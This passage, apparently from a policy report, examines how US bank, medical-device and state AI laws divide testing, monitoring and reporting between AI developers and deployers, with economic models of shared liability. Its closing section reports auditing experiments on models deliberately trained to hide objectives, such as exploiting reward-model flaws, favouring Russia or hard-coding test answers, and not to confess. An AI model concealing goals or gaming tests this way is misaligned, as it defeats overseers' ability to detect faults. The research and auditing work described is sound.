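Outcomes analysis takes longer. Suppose the bank grants n = 5,000 loans, each with a predicted default chance of p = 0.02. It should expect np = 100 defaults. If the defaults are independent, their standard deviation is

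√(np(1 − p)) ≈ 9.9,

so the number should fall between about 81 and 119 in 95 per cent of cases. If 140 borrowers default, bad luck is a poor explanation. But a recession can hit many borrowers at once, which makes the true range wider, so the bank has to work out how much of the excess comes from the economy and how much from the model.

The bank also sees outcomes only for people it lent to. If the score leads it to reject a group of reliable borrowers, they never get the chance to repay, and the comparison may not show the error.

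### What replaced the 2011 guidance

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps the three parts of validation but leaves much more to each bank's judgment. A bank decides how thoroughly to check a model based on the model's "materiality", which depends on how much the bank's decisions rely on the output and on what the model is for. For an immaterial model, the bank may do little more than list it, monitor its performance and watch for changes that would make it material.

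The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2) applies its principles to models that a bank buys, while acknowledging that the vendor may not share its code, data or methodology. Sound practice is for the bank to understand the model's conceptual soundness, design, development data and performance, and to have internal or outside reviewers validate it. The bank should also monitor the model, compare its outputs with outcomes, and document and justify any customisation.

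The new text no longer lists what a bank should demand from a vendor, and it drops the advice on contingency plans and the annual review. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the two versions, notes that the detailed discussions of override analysis, benchmarking and checks on computer code are gone too. Banks with good staff will probably keep doing these things, but a bank can no longer cite a current official list when a vendor resists its demands.

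In an addition relevant to models that can't be read like a formula, the agencies suggest that "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models" may be more practical for some models than evaluating the theory behind them. They thus acknowledge that examining how a model works can be part of validation. But they don't define interpretability measures, which could include methods that only vary the inputs, and a bank may choose benchmarking instead.

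The agencies expect SR 26-2 to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. According to Orrick, the earlier guidance used a figure of $1 billion. SR 26-2 may also be relevant to a smaller bank that relies heavily on complex models or does business outside traditional community banking.

SR 26-2 is not binding either, even on the largest banks. The agencies state that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". They can still act if poor management of models leads a bank to break the law or engage in unsafe or unsound practices. A bank that never validates a score it bought therefore breaks no rule in SR 26-2, but it could face action over any resulting losses or violations. Orrick reports that industry feedback and OCC comments had suggested that the 2011 guidance was working more like a set of rules than the agencies intended, especially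 at small banks.

Some other duties on lenders are binding. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles a rejected applicant to specific reasons for the decision. The lender must give those reasons even if a vendor calculated the score, so it needs at least enough information from the vendor to identify the factors that counted against the applicant.

### Generative AI and bank vendors

SR 26-2 excludes generative AI, which produces content such as text, and agentic AI, which takes actions with some independence. The agencies call both "novel and rapidly evolving" and leave banks to choose controls under their general risk management. The guidance discusses inspecting models but leaves out the ones that are hardest to inspect. A bank that replaced its credit formula with an assistant built on a language model would find the new system harder to validate and have less official advice on how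 to do it.

In April the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announced that the agencies would soon ask for information about banks' use of AI. The Financial Express' *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* notes that such a request imposes no new rules.

The OCC then published a framework for its examiners on 4 November 2026. The OCC (2026) follows an executive order in calling AI "super intelligence" and aims the framework mainly at generative and agentic systems. According to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026), the framework creates no expectations for banks, and the OCC does not expect them to assess themselves against it. Banks will presumably still read it to learn what examiners might ask about.

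The OCC's main principle is that controls should grow with the consequences of failure, however sophisticated the technology is. For example, it says a simple rule-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff draft documents. This suits a bank that deploys AI, because it can limit what a system is allowed to do without knowing how the system works inside.

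Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), another law firm's summary, describes two forms of human control. A person "in the loop" reviews and approves an output before the bank uses it. A person "on the loop" monitors the system and has the authority and practical ability to step in. The bank may choose between them based on the stakes, how easily it can reverse a mistake, and the volume of work. It may also adapt the scope, frequency and independence of validation when it relies on a third party's model or one that changes continuously. This flexibility is realistic, but it could reduce validation where the bank has least control over the model.

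On 11 September 2026, the agencies also proposed replacing their 2023 guidance on vendors in general. Banks would remain liable for what vendors do when they carry out regulated banking activities, according to Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026). But if a vendor could not share some of the information a bank wanted, the bank could decide that other factors made up for it. Banks could also manage vendor risks together, for example through a consortium, which might help small banks that cannot each afford to test the same product. This guidance would not bind banks either, and it is not final. The comment period now ends on 16 December, according to Newsroom America's *OCC and Federal Regulators Extend Comment Period on Third-Party Risk Guidance* (2026).

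The Bank Service Company Act does let supervisors examine certain services that vendors perform for banks. On the same day in September, supervisors proposed closer supervision of core providers, the firms that run banks' main account systems. According to Campbell (2026), in *Regulators propose new guidance on core providers*, they argued that these firms sometimes give banks little transparency and can disrupt the banks' checks. The proposal concerns banking software rather than AI as such, but a bank faces a similar obstacle when it tries to validate a vendor's model.

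### Medical devices

The FDA's rules put most of the work on the manufacturer, which for the hospital alarm is the vendor. Federal law doesn't count some software that supports clinicians' decisions as a medical device, on conditions that include letting the clinician independently review the basis for a recommendation. This example assumes that the alarm is a medical device that needs FDA review.

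The vendor must then get the FDA's permission to sell the alarm, usually by showing that it is substantially equivalent to a device already on the market. The vendor must also run a quality system that covers design, validation, complaints and corrections. The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices recommends that manufacturers describe a model's inputs, architecture and training, and report its performance in relevant patient groups. A manufacturer could supply all of this without tracing how the trained model computes its alerts.

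A manufacturer normally needs a new FDA review for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness, and retraining a model can easily have that effect. Congress therefore allowed manufacturers to submit a predetermined change control plan, which the FDA reviews together with the device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it describes without a new review each time.

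The FDA's final guidance of December 2024 on these plans for AI-enabled devices sets out three parts. The alarm's vendor might fill them in like this:

1. **Description of modifications.** The vendor will retrain the model once a year on recent records from its customers' hospitals. The alarm's intended use will stay the same.
2. **Modification protocol.** The vendor will keep test patients separate from training patients. It will release a new version only if the version catches at least as many deteriorations as the old one, with no more false alerts, overall and in specified groups of patients. The protocol also covers how the vendor will install the update and inform users.
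3. **Impact assessment.** The vendor compares the benefits of retraining with the risks, such as a model that suits large hospitals better than small ones, and explains how the protocol controls those risks.

If a new version fails the test, the vendor cannot release it under the plan. A change outside the plan may need a new review. This arrangement resembles the EU's exemption for changes that a provider planned in its original assessment. It protects patients only against problems that the vendor thought to test for, so an alarm with the blood-test shortcut could pass the test every year.

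After a device is sold, its manufacturer must normally tell the FDA within 30 days of learning that the device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. The manufacturer must also report a malfunction that would be likely to cause or contribute to such harm if it happened again. In some cases that need urgent action, the deadline is five working days. The FDA can also order a manufacturer to study certain higher-risk devices after sale, but this power does not create a routine duty to measure every AI model's accuracy in every hospital.

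Hospitals have far fewer duties under these rules. A hospital has ten working days to report a death that a device may have caused or contributed to, and it must notify both the FDA and the manufacturer. It must report a serious injury to the manufacturer, or to the FDA if it doesn't know who the manufacturer is. It must also keep files on these events. It may report a malfunction that harmed nobody, but it doesn't have to.

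So if the alarm sounds for the wrong patients for a month but no one is harmed, the hospital has no duty to tell anyone. Even when a patient is harmed, the hospital has to report it only if staff suspect that the alarm contributed, which is harder to recognize when the alarm failed to sound.

The FDA also does not generally regulate how clinicians practise medicine. The law protects their authority to use a legally marketed device for the conditions and patients they choose. The FDA can require the vendor to state which patients the alarm suits, but it has no general power to make a hospital run a silent trial, count false alerts or record why a nurse dismissed one.

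Other federal rules apply to hospitals more narrowly. In 2024 the Department of Health and Human Services issued an anti-discrimination rule for healthcare providers that receive federal money. Starting in May 2025, the rule required them to make reasonable efforts to identify decision-support tools that use factors such as race, sex or age, and to reduce the resulting risk of discrimination. It covers only discrimination, so a hospital could comply and still know little about the alarm's overall accuracy.

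### Colorado's replacement law

Colorado's AI Act of 2024 was to be the first broad state law with separate duties for developers and deployers of high-risk AI. It would have required both to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. Deployers would also have had to run a risk-management programme and complete regular impact assessments.

Colorado's original AI Act never took effect. The legislature postponed it, then repealed it and replaced it with SB 26-189. *Colorado's AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado's AI Act* (LawFuel, 2026) dates the replacement to 14 May 2026. The new law applies from 1 January 2027 and is narrower than the old one (Zweifel-Keegan, *A view from DC*, 2026).

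SB 26-189 covers technology that processes personal data and produces an output used to make, guide or assist decisions about individuals. It applies when the output materially influences a "consequential decision" in areas such as employment, education, housing, lending, insurance and healthcare. *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任* (葉, 2026), a news report from Taiwan, describes how SB 26-189 divides responsibility between developers and deployers.

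The developer must give deployers information about the system's intended uses, known limitations and categories of training data, with instructions for appropriate use. The deployer must keep records and notify people before using the system for a consequential decision. If the result is unfavourable, the deployer has 30 days to explain the decision and the system's role in plain language. The person can ask for more information, correct wrong personal data and request "meaningful human review".

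None of the duties that 葉 lists requires testing the system or examining its internals. A developer must disclose known limitations, but this doesn't help a deployer if the developer never looked for them. PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) describes the revision as a shift of focus from the technology to its outcomes. A person can request human review after an unfavourable decision. This may correct individual mistakes, but a systematic fault could persist if few people ask.

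Much depends on the meaning of "materially influence". The Colorado attorney general's office proposed draft rules in August 2026 and asked for views on a lower and a higher threshold. It issued an interim draft on 6 October and held a hearing on 26 October. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, Crenshaw (2026) argued that parts of the draft went beyond the law. The Chamber also asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the start of the duties. EPIC, a privacy organisation, and two other groups asked for stronger rules.

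California's new privacy regulations on automated decisions, which start on the same day, apply only when technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. A business can avoid them if a person knows how to interpret the output, considers it with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. If an employer used a score to rank applicants and a competent manager then chose among them, California's rules might not apply, but Colorado's might, because the ranking could still have influenced the result.

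The attorney general enforces the Colorado law, and individuals cannot sue under it. Until 2030, companies get 60 days to correct a violation unless it was knowing or repeated. Crenshaw reports that the attorney general's office has said it will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapt, though this doesn't bind later decisions. Enforcement may also start late. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, wrote in October that enforcement was suspended after the AI company xAI challenged the earlier law in court. Zweifel-Keegan, writing on 20 November, still said companies had to comply by 1 January.

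### Texas's focus on intent

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since 1 January 2026, also defines developers and deployers separately, but it gives most private companies the same short list of prohibitions. For example, these companies may not develop or deploy AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully or to encourage people to harm themselves or others.

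The law's emphasis on intent gives companies much less reason to check a model. Under the Act, a disparate impact on a protected group does not by itself show that a company intended to discriminate. If a hiring tool rejected older applicants because of a shortcut that neither the vendor nor the employer knew about, the Act would probably not apply to either, although other anti-discrimination laws might. Texas has no general requirement for private deployers to monitor a system or record human oversight, and it does not require bias audits like those New York City requires for some hiring tools.

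The Act does give companies reasons to test and keep records voluntarily. A company can defend itself by showing that it discovered its own violation through testing, including adversarial testing, or that it substantially followed a recognised risk-management framework such as NIST's. During an investigation, the attorney general can demand a high-level description of a system's purpose, training data, inputs, outputs, performance measures, known limitations and monitoring after release. A company without these records would have trouble answering. The demand doesn't cover access to weights or activations.

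Among deployers, state agencies must tell people when they are interacting with an AI system, and healthcare providers must tell patients when AI is used in their treatment. A Texas hospital might therefore have to tell a patient about the ward alarm, but the Act would not require it to find out how often the alarm is wrong.

### Duties only for frontier developers

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to companies that train frontier models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, ten times the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk. Its main duties apply only to those developers that also have more than $500 million in annual revenue. The law covers catastrophic risks, such as a model giving expert help with biological weapons or escaping its developer's control in a way that could cause mass casualties or at least $1 billion in damage.

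A large developer must publish and follow a framework that explains how it assesses these risks, decides whether its safeguards are adequate, uses outside evaluators and protects its model weights. When it releases a new model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments. The law doesn't specify how to assess a model, so a developer could include interpretability research in its framework or rely entirely on behavioural testing.

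SB 53 also requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. Reportable incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and did not occur in a test designed to provoke it. Detecting such deception could require looking beyond the model's answers, so the reporting duty gives developers a reason to monitor closely, although they can report only what they notice.

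New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and closely follows California's approach. It requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and to report critical incidents within 72 hours. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation. Illinois has passed a similar law that also requires independent audits.

These rules create no duties for a hospital, bank or employer that merely uses a frontier model, and they do not require the developer to tell such users whether the model suits their purpose. A vendor building the ward alarm could learn about biological weapons and cyberattack risks from the developer's published risk assessment, but it would find nothing there about patients' vital signs.

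### Who has to do what

The table covers the duties described above. "Developer" includes a device manufacturer, and the bank guidance is advice rather than a requirement.

| Regime | Test | Document | Monitor | Report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank models, SR 26-2 (not binding) | Bank validates its models, including bought ones | Bank records its models and any customisation | Bank tracks performance and compares outputs with outcomes | No specific duty |
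| Medical devices, FDA | Developer, before sale and under any change plan | Developer: design, tests and changes. Hospital: files on reportable events | Developer handles complaints, and runs studies if the FDA orders them | Developer: deaths, serious injuries and some malfunctions. Hospital: deaths and serious injuries |
| Colorado, SB 26-189 (from January 2027) | No express duty in the accounts above | Developer: uses, limitations and training data. Deployer: records of use | No express duty in the accounts above | Deployer notifies people and explains unfavourable decisions to them |
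| Texas | No general duty, but testing can support a defence | No general duty, but the attorney general can demand information from either party | No general duty | State agencies and healthcare providers disclose their use of AI |
| California, SB 53 | Large frontier developer assesses catastrophic risks | Large frontier developer publishes its framework and risk summaries | Large frontier developer assesses risks from internal use | Frontier developer reports critical incidents to the state, normally within 15 days |
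| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Large frontier developer, under its own framework | Large frontier developer publishes its framework | Large frontier developer, as far as its framework and incident reporting require | Large frontier developer reports critical incidents to the state within 72 hours |

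## Arguments for and against dividing the work this way

The main argument for splitting the work between developers and deployers comes from the economics of accidents. In 1970 the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that when either of two parties could have prevented an accident, the law should place the cost on the one that could have prevented it more cheaply. Economists call this party the "cheapest cost avoider". Schäfer and Schönenberger (1998), in an encyclopedia article on liability rules, explain that the law has to decide this because people can rarely bargain in advance with everyone who might harm them. If bargaining cost nothing, the parties would arrange for the cheapest avoider to take care.

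Applied to AI, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The duty to prevent a failure should fall on the party that controls its cause, knows enough to recognise it and can prevent it at the lowest cost.
2. For faults inside a model, that party is the developer, which holds the weights and can fix a fault once for all its customers.
3. For failures that depend on the setting, it is the deployer, which knows its own patients, borrowers or job applicants and sees what happens to them.
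4. Developers should therefore check and repair the model, while deployers monitor it and supervise its use.

Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, defends a similar division of responsibility on grounds of control, foreseeability, benefit and capability. The argument from benefit adds a point about fairness, since a company that profits from a risk has less reason to complain about the cost of managing it.

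The criteria in the first premise can conflict. A vendor that builds on a hosted model may be the first to learn that its alarm fails for elderly patients, but only the company hosting the model can change the weights. The balance may also shift toward the developer as AI becomes more autonomous. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) cites economic analyses in which developers tend to be able to prevent harm at the lowest cost, and operators can do less to prevent it as autonomy increases or as the developer's knowledge exceeds theirs. A nurse can ignore a bad alert but has less chance to stop an agent that changes a drug dose by itself.

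### An example with 100 deployers

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 hospitals use the same alarm and a fault in it costs each of them 100. The developer can run a check that costs 1,000 and halves every hospital's loss. A hospital that attempts the same check from outside pays 60 and reduces its loss by only 20. Local monitoring costs each hospital 10 and reduces its loss by 30.

| Choice | Cost of checking | Remaining loss | Total |
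|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody checks | 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Developer checks | 1,000 | 5,000 | 6,000 |
| Each hospital attempts the check from outside | 6,000 | 8,000 | 14,000 |
| Each hospital monitors locally | 1,000 | 7,000 | 8,000 |
| Developer checks and hospitals monitor | 2,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 |

The last row assumes that the developer's check and the monitoring remove different parts of the loss. If monitoring removes 30 per cent of the loss that remains after the developer's check, the total is 5,500, which is still lower than with the developer's check alone. If monitoring catches only problems that the developer has already fixed, the total is 7,000 and the hospitals have wasted the money they spent on monitoring.

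The result depends on the assumption that the developer pays once and everyone benefits, while each hospital pays for its own check. With n hospitals, the developer's check saves 50n − 1,000, so it loses money if there are fewer than 20. If the hospitals shared a single outside check whose findings applied to all of them, they would pay 60 in total and avoid 2,000 in losses.

The example therefore supports checking once instead of 100 times. The developer is an obvious candidate to do the check, but an auditor with the same access could also do it, as could a consortium like those US bank supervisors have suggested for managing vendors. The arithmetic also assumes that every hospital has the same fault. If only ten had it, the developer's check would cost 1,000 and save 500.

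These numbers are not a reason for the developer to examine the model's internals, either, because a behavioural test that halved the loss for 1,000 would be just as good. Experiments are needed to find out whether internal access makes a check more effective.

### When both parties have to take care

Calabresi's principle suits accidents that one party could prevent alone, but many AI failures depend on what both the developer and the deployer do. The developer of the ward alarm could remove its reliance on extra blood tests, and the hospital could notice that alerts come only after staff are worried. Each may do less because it expects the other to catch the problem.

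Schäfer and Schönenberger set out the mathematics for two parties. If x is the developer's care and y is the deployer's, society should minimise

c(x) + k(y) + d(x, y),

where c and k are what the two parties spend on care and d is the expected damage. A developer that always pays a fixed share f of the damage will instead minimise c(x) + f·d(x, y). If f is one half, it won't spend 10 to prevent 15 of damage, because it would save only 7.50. The deployer has the same problem with its share, 1 − f. Any fixed split therefore gives both of them too little reason to take care.

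In the hospital example, the developer would run its check only if it bore more than a fifth of the loss, and the hospitals would monitor only if they bore more than a third. If a contract left the whole loss with the hospitals, the developer would have no direct reason to run the check, even though it saves 4,000 overall. Each hospital would gain by contributing 10 towards its cost, but would gain more by letting the others pay.

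In theory, a negligence rule can solve this by making a party that fails to take proper care pay for the whole loss. Each party then has a reason to take care even when it expects the other to do so. But a court must know what proper care is. It can fairly easily establish whether a hospital kept its logs and responded to complaints, but it would have much more trouble deciding which internal checks a careful developer should have run, because the methods are still incomplete and there is little settled practice.

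Market pressure has a similar weakness because, as Schäfer and Schönenberger point out, customers who cannot judge a product's risks will not reward a company for making it safer. A hospital that can't tell a well-validated alarm from a poorly validated one may buy the cheaper one.

### A model in which weak rules backfire

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, use game theory to study what happens when a regulator places duties on only one company in the chain. Their "generalist" creates a general-purpose model, and their "specialist" adapts it for a particular use. The specialist resembles the alarm's vendor more than the hospital. The game has four steps:

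1. The regulator sets a minimum safety level for the generalist, the specialist or both.
2. The two companies agree on how to share the revenue.
3. The generalist brings the model to safety level β₀.
4. The specialist raises it to β₁.

Either company can withdraw, in which case both earn nothing. In the simplest version, revenue rises in proportion to final safety, and the cost of improving safety rises with the square of the improvement. If the generalist receives a share δ of the revenue, the profits are

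generalist: δrβ₁ − c₀β₀²

specialist: (1 − δ)rβ₁ − c₁(β₁ − β₀)²,

where r is the revenue per unit of safety, and c₀ and c₁ set the two companies' costs.

The paper's main result is that, as long as each company gets some of the revenue, there is some weak minimum that would make the product less safe than having no rule if it were imposed on the specialist alone. In the paper's example, r, c₀ and c₁ all equal 1, and the regulator requires the specialist to reach 0.49.

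Suppose the companies split the revenue equally. Without a rule, the formulas give a safety level of 0.25 from the generalist, which the specialist raises to 0.5, and each company earns a profit of 0.1875. Under the rule, the generalist invests nothing because it knows the specialist must reach 0.49 anyway, and its profit rises to 0.245. The specialist complies because it still earns about 0.005 and would earn nothing by withdrawing. Safety falls by only 2 per cent, but the specialist now does all the safety work for almost no profit.

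A rule covering both companies can have the opposite effect. If the generalist must bring safety to 0.5 and the specialist to 1, safety doubles and each company earns 0.25. Regulation lets each company rely on the other in a way that a simple promise could not, because the specialist moves last and, once the generalist had invested, would earn more by adding less than it promised.

A minimum safety requirement can backfire only if it is below the level the companies would have reached anyway. Laufer and colleagues also simulated 49,686 games in which companies could invest in performance as well as safety. In these games too, the requirement backfired when it was weak and applied mainly to the specialist.

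The model leaves out much of what matters for dividing AI checks. It represents safety as a single number that the regulator can measure and enforce, and it includes no monitoring after sale. Its proof also relies on a particular form of cost. The model therefore cannot show whether internal checks and local monitoring belong with different organisations. It supports a narrower conclusion, that placing duties only on a downstream company may let the upstream company do less.

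Even this warning depends on the assumptions. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, found no backfiring when modelling one provider that sells access to several competing firms, where the firms lose money from accidents and the provider can charge more for a safer model. If the provider invests more in safety, the firms may invest less, but the combined level does not fall. A minimum standard for the firms does not reduce it either. Tsoy attributes the difference to Laufer and colleagues' cost formula and to their not directly modelling competition and bargaining over fees.

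The provider in Tsoy's model may still invest too little. Its investment helps every firm, just as the developer's check would help every hospital, but the provider negotiates with each firm separately and recovers only part of the benefit. Together, the firms would be willing to pay for more investment. A moderate minimum standard for the provider can therefore increase the industry's total profit. Tsoy assumes identical firms and perfect enforcement, and leaves out catastrophic risks. Neither paper tests its model against real companies, but both give reasons not to regulate only the downstream firms.

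### Many hands and limited sight

These models assume that it is clear who did what. In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum warned that computers were making this harder. One cause was what she called the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to a harm that it may be impossible to say who is to blame. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, applies her argument to machine learning. In this account, people are to blame only if they helped cause the harm and were at fault. If an alarm fails because a model reacts badly to a vendor's instructions on an unusual ward, the developer, the vendor and the hospital all contributed, but perhaps none of them did anything clearly wrong.

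Assigning duties in advance solves only part of the problem. Cooper and colleagues draw on the political scientist Mark Bovens, who holds that accountability requires a "forum", such as a regulator, that can ask questions and impose penalties. A law could make the vendor answer for the alarm even if nobody can reconstruct exactly what went wrong, but the vendor can give a useful answer only if it can obtain the evidence.

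Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, argue that in many cases nobody knows enough about both how the developer made a system and how the deployer uses it to assess its risks. They describe an "accountability horizon" beyond which a company cannot see its supply chain. A company normally knows the organisations it deals with directly, and perhaps those one step further away.

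Cobbe and colleagues also criticised the draft EU AI Act for making customers who changed a system's purpose responsible for training and testing they had never controlled. They feared these customers would pretend to comply. The amended Act's duty to cooperate only partly answers this criticism, because it exempts providers that prohibit high-risk use.

Dividing the work this way assumes that each party knows enough to do its part. Limited visibility weakens that assumption, but less so for task-specific systems. According to *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025), developers and deployers often build these systems together, so both can foresee most of the harms. A bank that helps specify a credit-scoring system can foresee harms much better than one that adapts a general chatbot.

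Dividing the work can also change what people regard as their job. Widder and Nafus (2022), in *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, interviewed 27 AI engineers about the questions in responsible-AI guidelines, which the engineers often thought were outside their agency or capability. According to a summary from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, supply chains made it easy to disclaim responsibility both for biased data from others and for harmful uses by others. The summary compares this with Nike's early response to criticism of the sweatshops that made its shoes, which was that a subcontractor ran them. The interviews show how a formal division of labour could leave gaps that everyone considers someone else's responsibility, though they can't show how common the attitude is or whether it leads to worse systems.

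### The person who takes the blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for the human role that absorbs blame when an automated system fails, much as part of a car absorbs the force of a crash. A nurse who supervises the ward alarm could end up in this position. If the alarm misses a patient, investigators can easily find out who was on duty but may never learn why the model gave no alert.

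*The AI Accountability Ecosystem in the Era of Large Language Models* (Percy and d'Avila Garcez, 2026) gives the example of a therapist who oversees several language models that advise patients. The system alerts the therapist when an output matches a listed warning sign. The therapist is responsible when something goes wrong but has little control over the conversations. The paper compares finding errors in fluent AI text to looking for discoloured pixels in a photograph, a task that people do badly. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a similar imbalance, in which the supervisor who approves the last step is exposed to liability but the designer of the component that caused the error is not.

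Documented oversight could make this worse. A record that names the nurse who dismissed an alert can be used as evidence against that nurse, but there may be no comparable record of why the developer decided not to run a particular test.

An essay on AIhub argues that Elish's concept leaves out the work these people do before anything fails. They continually correct small errors, and the AI gets the credit for the resulting reliability. If so, an alarm's good record may be partly due to nurses working around its mistakes, and a hospital that cut staff because of that record could lose that reliability.

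Local oversight still has a purpose despite this objection, because only staff on the ward can examine the patient. The objection is to blaming people for failures they had no realistic chance of catching. The EU requires overseers to have competence, training, authority and support, which is meant to give them that chance. Researchers can test whether people with this support catch errors.

### Commercial reasons for moving duties downstream

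Developers stand to benefit from the argument that deployers should manage the risks of use. Norhashim reports from the Singapore roundtable that developers want to sell their models without significant liability for what deployers do with them. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), US experience suggests that software providers have sometimes shifted risk management onto users, and that this can weaken risk management when the users lack practical control.

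Contracts can misstate who is responsible. Cobbe and colleagues give an example from European data protection law, under which a "controller" has the main responsibility for personal data and a "processor" only follows the controller's instructions. AI service providers typically call themselves processors in their contracts, even where they use customers' data to improve their own services and are probably controllers. The EU's Court of Justice looks at the facts rather than the label, but someone first has to bring a case or persuade a regulator to investigate.

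Developers have a reasonable defence, since they cannot foresee every use of a general-purpose model and a hospital may ignore clear instructions. Participants in the Singapore roundtable discussed whether a developer is more like a supplier of raw materials, which is mainly responsible for their general quality, or a manufacturer of components, whose design choices affect the final product. The component comparison seems to fit a hosted model better, because the developer largely decides how the model behaves and is often the only party that knows its flaws. It fits less well for an open model that a deployer has heavily retrained.

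Deployers also have an interest in shifting work to others. Norhashim notes that unclear rules may lead deployers to demand more information than they need from developers. Percy and d'Avila Garcez expect the companies that train frontier models to react fastest and have the most direct control in most cases, but insist that other organisations cannot leave all their own duties to those companies.

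The division suits developers, but it isn't wrong for that reason, since it may also be the cheapest arrangement overall. Still, developers' interest in it is a good reason to check whether deployers can perform the duties they accept. A hospital, for example, can monitor its patients' outcomes but cannot confirm that a hosted model has no hidden faults.

### Joint responsibility as an alternative

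The law could make developers and deployers both liable for the result instead of giving them separate duties. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* points to product liability, where everyone in the supply chain can be liable to the injured person and the court leaves them to settle who finally pays. An injured patient could then make a claim without first finding out whether the hospital, the vendor or the model's developer was at fault.

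*The risks of risk-based AI regulation* (2023) argues that developers and deployers should be jointly liable when a system keeps changing in response to data from its users, because both then influence how it behaves. It also proposes that both be required to correct unlawful results quickly, and that developers be barred from passing this duty to deployers by contract. When a deployer adapts an open model for a specific purpose, however, the paper argues that the deployer should be liable first.

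Economic theory gives some support to joint responsibility. Schäfer and Schönenberger explain that parties who act together take the right amount of care because they face the same incentives as a single party that bears the whole loss, while parties who act separately and pay fixed shares of the loss do not take the right amount of care. If the developer and the 100 hospitals in the example acted as one organisation, they would choose the developer's check and local monitoring, and nobody would attempt the expensive check from outside.

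Joint responsibility could therefore leave most tasks with the party that does them now. But each party would lose money if the other neglected its work, so each would have a reason to ask for evidence that the work was being done. A hospital would want to see the developer's test results before buying the alarm, and the developer would want to know whether anyone was monitoring it.

This works only if the parties can coordinate. Cobbe and colleagues doubt that the joint arrangements in data protection law suit AI supply chains, because joint controllers have to agree on who does what, and companies in these chains may not know of each other. A hospital could also have to pay for a mistake by a model company it never chose. A developer that faced claims from thousands of hospitals might stop selling to medical customers.

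Percy and d'Avila Garcez propose something between separate and joint responsibility. Each organisation would answer for its own contribution and pass test results, certificates and contractual guarantees to the next. Independent auditors would check the claims. Each party's exposure would be more predictable, and the hospital would not need to understand the model's internals. But the hospital would have to trust the evidence it received, so the auditors would need enough access and skill to tell when a developer's claims were wrong.

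## Experiments on what access to a model's internals reveals

Developers and deployers usually divide the work on the assumption that developers can use their access to a model to find and repair faults. To test whether faults can be found this way, researchers plant one in a model and ask investigators to look for it without telling them what it is.

### Searching for a hidden objective

In 2025 Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, ran an auditing game of this kind. They trained a language model on invented documents about flaws in reward models, which AI companies often use to score a language model's answers during training. One such flaw was a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained the language model to exploit some of these flaws and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams who did not know about this training looked for worrying behaviour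 and its cause.

*AuditBench* (2026), by Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, recounts that three of the four teams found the objective. The team that failed had access to neither the model's weights nor its training data. The successful teams searched the training data, tried to provoke the model with unusual prompts, and used sparse autoencoders, which split a model's activations into features that are easier to interpret.

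The game is good evidence that skilled people with a developer's access can find a hidden objective. It is weaker evidence that inspecting the model's internals helps, because the losing team also lacked the training data. The game used only one model, and the same teams could not repeat it once they knew the answer.

To make such tests repeatable, Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI agent. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and trained them not to confess. The agent could always chat with the model, and the researchers added one other tool at a time. They ran the agent 16 times on each model. A run succeeded if any of the agent's ten final guesses described the behaviour.

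With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs. The best three tools raised this to between 52 and 58 per cent, and none needed the weights. They used a second AI model to write many varied prompts. Some of these, for example, forced the first words of an answer or made the model continue plain text outside the chat format. A hospital that uses a finished product may not have even this much control over the prompt.

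Tools that read or changed the internals did less well. They raised average success from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on models that had learned their behaviour from documents about it and that the researchers had trained less thoroughly not to confess. On models trained more thoroughly not to confess, the tools lowered average success by almost 4 points.

One reason is that the agent often failed to use what a tool found. For example, one model cheated on programming tasks by hard-coding the expected test answers. A sparse autoencoder found features in that model related to the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, so a more capable agent might make better use of the same evidence.

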